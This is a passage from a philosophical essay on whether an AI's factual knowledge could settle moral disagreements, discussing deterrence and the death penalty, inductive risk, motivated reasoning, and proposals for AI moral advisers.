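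chance that intuition produced both = 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%

chance that factual beliefs produced both = 0.25 × 0.25 = 6%.

Only in that 6% can we be sure that correcting the facts would remove the disagreement.

Multiplying the probabilities only works if how one person reached her view is unrelated to how her opponent reached his. The two seem to be related, because the subject of the dispute affects both. People on both sides of an argument about interest rates probably rely on beliefs about the economy, while people on both sides of an argument about incest probably don't rely on factual beliefs. If opponents always reached their views in the same way, factual beliefs would produce both views in 25% of disputes, four times Smyth's figure. On Smyth's own assumptions, only one side relies on factual beliefs in 38% of disputes. If that side has the facts wrong, correcting it could end the dispute,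 as Smyth partly concedes. The 75% is also only an illustration.

Smyth also focuses mostly on core moral beliefs, such as the belief that race makes no difference to a person's moral standing. People would more often consult an AI about vaccination or the minimum wage, where it is much more plausible that disagreement depends partly on facts. His arguments make the first premise doubtful for slavery and abortion, but they don't show that it is false for most of what legislatures argue about.

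### Shared facts and different verdicts

In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias attacked the fourth premise with evidence from psychology. Doris and his co-authors repeated the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*. The argument relies on research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honor" in the American South, where many white men think an insult calls for a violent response. In one study, employers across the country received a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted that, in a fight, he had killed a man who had slept with his fiancée and taunted him about it. Southern employers tended to reply more sympathetically than Northern ones.

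Doris and his co-authors find it hard to imagine which fact would lead Northerners and Southerners to agree. The two groups can agree about what the dead man did and that it was an insult, and still disagree about what an insult justifies. A defender of Boyd might point out that "insult" is itself partly a moral word, which makes it hard to separate the facts from the values. Doris and his co-authors reply that someone who blames the disagreement on factual error needs to be able to separate them.

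Nobody gave Southerners and Northerners the same information about how honor cultures affect murder rates and then asked for their judgments again. Doris and his co-authors accept that Southerners who became vividly aware of the link with violence might change their minds, or might decide that honor is worth the violence. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected that the two regions may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of the violence. They prefer a study of rural Mayans in Chiapas, who judged harming someone no worse than letting the same harm happen. Mayans in a nearby town and Western internet users judged harming substantially worse. All three groups were judging cases described to them, so ignorance of what had happened probably doesn't explain the difference.

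Realists can answer that none of these people had thought hard enough. Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, suggests that people absorb the norms of their group and rarely compare them with their other beliefs, so such disagreements might disappear if they did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), Derek Parfit was hopeful because he thought people had been reasoning about morality without religion for too short a time to conclude that they would never agree.

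Perhaps ideal reasoners would agree where actual people do not, but we have no way of finding out. Smyth compares the realist to someone who sees an object under a red light and believes it is red. That person can't defend the belief by pointing out that people might also see the object as red in daylight. She needs some evidence that they would. An AI might claim to have worked out what ideal reasoners would conclude, but we couldn't check its answer against any actual ideal reasoners.

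Evidence that people's moral views are already converging wouldn't be enough either. Michael Smith claims that people agree about morality much more than they used to, and *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* grants that this is plausible at first sight. But conquest, trade and television can make people think alike without giving them any argument.

Research on moral coherence gives another reason to doubt the fourth premise. In Liu and Ditto's experiment, a purely moral essay changed what people believed about the effects of executions. If a person's belief about consequences came from her moral verdict, an AI can refute the belief without changing the verdict. She can no longer offer that belief as a reason, but the verdict may still be correct, because refuting an argument for a conclusion doesn't refute the conclusion. Smyth himself allows that the intuition behind a rationalization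 might be sensitive to moral truth.

### The death penalty and deterrence

Philosophers often use the death penalty to illustrate the hopeful argument, because whether executions deter murder is clearly a question of fact. Let D be the number of murders that each execution prevents, and count each prevented murder as 1. Let R be the value a person places on giving murderers what she thinks they deserve, and L the moral cost she sees in the state killing someone, including the risk that he is innocent. She favours executions if

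D + R > L.

Three people might fill this in as follows:

| | R | L | Favours executions if |
|---|---|---|---|
| She counts only lives | 0 | 1 | each prevents more than 1 murder |
| She is a retributivist | 30 | 10 | each causes fewer than 20 murders |
| She thinks the state must not kill | 0 | 500 | each prevents more than 500 murders |

Suppose all three people believe that executions prevent no murders, and an AI then establishes that each execution prevents three. The first person changes her mind and the other two don't. The third would change hers if the deterrent effect were large enough, so she isn't indifferent to facts. Smyth makes the same point when he says that people might change sides if they thought a single execution would prevent all future violent crime. But no effect that large is believable, so in practice nothing the AI could discover about deterrence would change her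 vote.

Whether the AI has found the right answer depends on which row of the table is right. If only lives count, executions are justified, and the AI's discovery is relevant even though the retributivist is indifferent to it. If murderers simply deserve to die, the answer was available before anyone studied deterrence. Knowing D exactly doesn't tell the AI which row to use. An AI might also have better moral judgment than we do, but that would be a separate argument from the one about factual knowledge.

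People in the first row would agree, but there may not be many of them. Most of the Californians whom Ellsworth and Ross surveyed said that deterrence wouldn't change their position. Smyth also cites later research that attributes support for executions largely to retributive feeling. But as we saw, people may be poor judges of what would change their minds, so more of them may belong in the first row than think they do.

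The third sense raises a question that cannot be answered from D or the table. Some political philosophers hold that a government may coerce people only on principles that all of them could reasonably accept, a view known as public reason. On that view, being right about executions would not entitle an AI to order or forbid them. In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) objects more generally to the inference from "she knows best" to "she should rule", which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. Someone who thinks expertise gives a person some claim to decide can still accept that the claim needs a separate argument.

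Even the factual part is harder to settle than the example suggests. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies did not show whether executions raise murder rates, lower them or have no effect. The studies did not properly account for the other punishments that murderers face, and they made doubtful assumptions about how potential murderers judge their chances of execution. An AI could quickly read all of these studies but might only be able to report that they don't answer the question.

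### How much evidence is enough

An AI that is unsure about deterrence still has to say something about it. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that drawing a conclusion from uncertain evidence requires a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

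Let p be the probability that executions deter murder. Let a be the cost of treating deterrence as established when there is none, and b the cost of failing to treat it as established when it is real. It is better to treat it as established if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which is to say if

p > a / (a + b).

Someone who thinks executing people for nothing is four times as bad as losing a real deterrent should require a probability above 80% before accepting that executions deter. Someone with the opposite priorities should require only 20%. If the AI puts the probability at 60%, the first person should want it to answer that deterrence is unproven, and the second that executions deter, even though both are relying on the same evidence and probability.

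Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for an AI, and better than flatly stating that "the evidence shows" something. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, and argued that a scientist who reports 60% has still accepted the hypothesis that 60% is the right figure.

Heather Douglas (2000) gives a more convincing answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that researchers make decisions of this kind long before anyone calculates a probability. Her example is studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who calls the borderline slides cancerous makes overly strict regulation more likely, while one who calls them healthy makes overly lax regulation more likely.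 An AI that read the published counts would inherit those choices, even if it reported only probabilities.

Douglas doesn't conclude that the facts are a matter of taste. Whether a rat had a tumour doesn't depend on the cost of regulation. But some of what an AI presents as factual knowledge will contain other people's judgments about which errors to risk. Two parties who weigh those errors differently can legitimately want different standards of proof, and whoever sets the AI's standard has already made part of the decision for them.

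### Whether the parties would believe the AI

The evidence supports the third premise better than its critics might expect, since people usually respond to corrections and to conversations with AI, and partisan bias seems modest. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, takes the AI experiments as good news about human rationality because evidence and argument, rather than psychological tricks, did most of the persuading. He expects people to stop trusting models that make things up, which would give the advantage in the long run to whoever's case fits the truth. He also admits that the changes were small and might not last. His prediction depends on people finding out when a model has misled them, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were bad at this.

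Stafford adds that the participants gave the models the benefit of the doubt. Outside an experiment, people may not, and refusing may be reasonable. In *Due Deference to Denialism* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that ordinary people can't check climate science for themselves and so have to decide whom to trust. They look for signs that a speaker is competent and means them well, and shared values are one sign of goodwill. A conservative who distrusts climate scientists because he has heard all his life that they despise people like him is using a sensible method on bad information. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), Levy concludes that we should improve the information people have about whom to trust instead of blaming them for reasoning badly.

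If Levy is right, a person who rejects the AI's figures may not be protecting his identity. He may ask who trained it, and he has some grounds for asking, because tests found models more accurate when the correct answer favors the left. Better factual knowledge wouldn't ease his doubts unless he could see that the AI had it. A record of correct predictions he could check might persuade him, as might evidence that the AI often reports findings its makers dislike.

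Daniel Williams thinks that partisans do have a motive. In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2023), he argues that people want good-sounding justifications for what they already wish to believe, and that pundits and media outlets compete to supply them. The hopeful argument assumes that both parties listen to the same AI, but each could also ask an AI for the best case for their own side and get a better one than any columnist could write.

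### Discovering that one's own beliefs are motivated

J. Adam Carter and Robin McKenna (2020) argue in *Skepticism Motivated* that politically motivated reasoning raises several sceptical challenges to our beliefs and should affect how we think about intellectual humility. If what I believe about gun control depends on what I would like to be true, it isn't clear that I know it, even if it happens to be correct.

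Kahan argues that identity-protective reasoning serves a person's interests. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* points out that even if it does, that doesn't make the resulting belief reasonable given the evidence. Such reasoning also doesn't always serve a person's interests, since some people risked their lives by refusing a COVID vaccine out of loyalty to their group.

A small bias can require her to become much less confident if it affected every piece of evidence she has. Suppose she is 90% sure that gun bans work, which is odds of 9:1, and that her confidence comes from ten reports she was glad to read. She learns that people like her tend to overrate each such report by a factor of 1.2, roughly the size of the bias in Thaler's experiment. Over ten reports the errors multiply to about 6.2. Dividing 9 by 6.2 leaves odds of about 1.5:1, or 59%.

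The figure of 1.2 is an average, however, and she may be better or worse. Her reasons also matter. Someone who has worked out the percentages in the gun-ban table can check her arithmetic, so the fact that people with her politics often get the answer wrong gives her little reason to doubt her own. Some philosophers, including Thomas Kelly, argue more generally that strong direct evidence can justify confidence even when other facts suggest that one's reasoning is unreliable. That seems right for arithmetic, but it is much less reassuring when the evidence is a general impression built up over years of reading newspapers that share one's politics.

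The research applies to one's own side too, though it is tempting to apply it only to the other. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch argues that disagreement threatens moral realism less than people often think, in part because self-interest, manipulation and other sources of distortion easily explain it. Smyth answers that if these distort everyone's moral beliefs, they distort the realist's own. To stay confident, she needs to explain why she escaped them and her opponents didn't.

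Michael Hannon (2022), in *Are Knowledgeable Voters Better Voters?*, doubts that knowledge makes people better voters, because the citizens who know most about politics also tend to be the most partisan. His argument draws on the kind of research behind claim B, which the larger replications have since weakened. So knowledge may not make people more biased, but none of the evidence suggests that it makes them immune to bias.

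### AI moral advisers

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose an AI that would use its factual knowledge to tell users what their own values imply when applied consistently. They start from the ideal observer, an imaginary judge whom Roderick Firth described in 1952 as knowing every fact and being perfectly impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Their adviser would have some of these qualities to a greater degree than people do, but unlike Firth's observer, it would take its moral standards from the user.

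This way, the AI doesn't have to choose a row in the death penalty table. It also means that the adviser won't settle disputes as a mediator would, because a retributivist and an abolitionist could each consult it and get opposite advice. The user may also misdescribe her values. If Smyth is right about the man who hates cockroaches, the man will tell the adviser that he wants to prevent disease, and then reject its advice to leave the cockroaches alone.

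Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) worry that such an adviser leaves the user too little to do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, they propose one that mostly asks questions, so that the user has to give her reasons and check whether they are consistent and fit the facts. Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose that people talk with several AIs, each trained in a different tradition of moral thought. A user might discover that she disagrees with the Stoic AI, for example, about something other than the facts. These are philosophers' proposals rather than trials, but the experiments on correction give some support to the questioning approach. Patrick Liu found that counterarguments changed attitudes more when they addressed the belief a person had called central.

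An adviser could therefore begin by asking which facts would change the user's verdict. A resident who supports the handgun ban might say that she would oppose it if it prevented fewer than ten assaults a year. The adviser then knows that evidence about assaults matters to her, and roughly how precise it needs to be. If she says that no number would change her mind, a long review of the crime statistics probably won't either. But she may be wrong about herself, and telling her the main result takes little time.

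The adviser should report its estimate separately from the value judgments. It could tell her that the ban probably prevents between 5 and 40 assaults a year, that the studies disagree about the lower figure, and that whether this justifies the ban depends on how much she values the freedom to carry a gun. If it has to say whether an effect is "established", it should also state its standard of proof and why someone might want a different one. She can then reject the standard without rejecting the estimate.

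Suppose her neighbour hears the same report and still opposes the ban. He may accept the estimate but care more about liberty, he may distrust the adviser, or he may be saying what his friends expect him to say. An adviser that assumed he was ignorant would send him more studies. Kahan's climate test suggests that the adviser could begin to find out why he opposes the ban by asking him what the researchers found and, separately, whether he believes it. If he can describe the findings accurately but doesn't believe them, the adviser should ask whom he would trust on the subject. If he does believe them, the two neighbours disagree about what liberty is worth, and more crime statistics won't resolve that.
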